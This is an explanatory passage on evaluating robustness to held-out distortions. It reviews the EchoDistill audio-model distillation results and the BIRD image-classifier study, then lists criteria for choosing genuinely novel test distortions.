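*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training audio models against one family of distortions helps with others. The models were language models that answer multiple-choice questions about sound, speech and music. During training, the model received a noisy recording while a fixed copy of it received the clean one, and the model learned to give answers more like the copy's. The noisy recordings covered ten types of noise at seven levels.

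Training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9% when the noise was 10 decibels stronger than the sound, and from 76.6% to 77.6% on clean recordings. These figures cover 3,600 questions.

The benefit was smaller for six kinds of noise absent from training, including rain, keyboard typing and a ticking clock. At the harshest noise level, accuracy rose by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.0), but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The average gain over three noise levels was 0.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

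Luo and colleagues also tested five kinds of distortion without added noise, each at three severities, using 300 questions for each of the 15 conditions. The table shows percent accuracy for each kind of distortion, averaged over the three severities.

| Distortion | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.3 | 76.0 | −0.3 |
| Limited bandwidth | 75.4 | 74.4 | −1.0 |
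| Filtering | 75.8 | 75.3 | −0.4 |
| Clipping | 76.4 | 76.3 | −0.1 |
| Codec compression | 73.3 | 72.9 | −0.4 |
| Reverberation | 75.8 | 75.4 | −0.3 |
| Average of the 15 conditions | 75.4 | 74.9 | −0.5 |

After training, accuracy was lower in ten conditions, the same in three and higher in two. The confidence interval for the average change runs from −2.2 to +1.3 points, so the results provide no reliable evidence of benefit or harm. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to added noise.

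The test was unlikely to detect a benefit, however. The 15 distortions lowered the original model's accuracy by only 1 point on average, from 76.3% to 75.4%. A method that restored all of the lost accuracy would have gained 1 point, which is too small to detect with an interval that wide. Strong noise, by comparison, had lowered the model's accuracy by 17 points. Harsher filters and stronger reverberation would have made a better test of transfer, provided that people could still answer the questions.

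Many of the questions can also be answered without sound. On 1,200 of them, the original model scored 57.3% with strong noise and 55.0% with silence in place of the recording. After training, it scored 63.3% and 59.3%, gains of 6.0 and 4.3 points. Since accuracy rose even with silence, much of the improvement may have come from better guessing. Luo and colleagues found that the right recording helped more than silence or an unrelated recording, so the trained model used the sound to some extent. But a gain that comes partly from guessing is weak evidence about robustness to any distortion.

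### What makes a distortion held out

A held-out distortion is one that developers keep out of training so they can test a classifier on something new. A different name or formula isn't enough to make a distortion new, as Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) illustrate in *BIRD*. They trained a teacher network on the fifteen ImageNet-C distortions and a student network on clean images, which it learned to group as the teacher did. They tested the student on clean images and on four distortions not used to train the teacher: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed saturation. In one experiment, a student's accuracy on 100 classes rose from 54.5% to 59.0%.

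The student did well without seeing a distorted image, which makes the method useful. But two of the four held-out distortions closely resemble some of the fifteen. Gaussian noise adds a random amount $n$ to a pixel value $x$, giving $x+n$, while speckle noise adds an amount proportional to the value, giving $x+xn$. Gaussian blur and defocus blur both average neighbouring pixels. Changed saturation is a more demanding test, because none of the fifteen is a colour change of that kind. An average over the four therefore combines distortions that resemble the fifteen to different degrees. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also compared their method with a rival on each distortion separately, and theirs did better on every one.

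To support a claim about new distortions, a held-out distortion should meet these conditions:

- People can still recognise the focal content, or a retrained classifier can show that enough information remains.
- The distortion played no part in any stage of development. This includes the training of teacher networks, the data for pretrained networks, and the choice of settings or of the final model.
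- No alteration used in training has nearly the same effect. The minimal sample distance is one check, but for changes in brightness or colour the experimenter should also compare the formulas and look at examples.
- It lowers the accuracy of an ordinary classifier enough for an improvement to be measurable, but not so far that every classifier is guessing.
- The experimenter chooses it, and its strengths, before seeing how the classifiers under comparison perform.

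Developers of networks trained on web data can rarely guarantee that a distortion was absent from training. They can search the data for near matches and report what they find. They can also train two copies of a smaller network, one on data with the near matches and one on data without them. If the second copy does much worse on the distortion, exposure to near matches in training explains part of the first copy's score.

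Even a distortion that meets all the conditions is only one example. A network trained with random tints might classify histogram-equalised images well and clipped images badly, and neither result would show how well it classifies hue-shifted images. Experimenters can get better evidence by leaving a whole family of distortions, such as all colour changes or all filters, out of training, testing on that family, and repeating this for each family. The spread of the results gives a rough idea of how badly the classifier might do on a new family. To claim robustness to natural shifts, experimenters still need photographs or recordings from the places where people will use the classifier.
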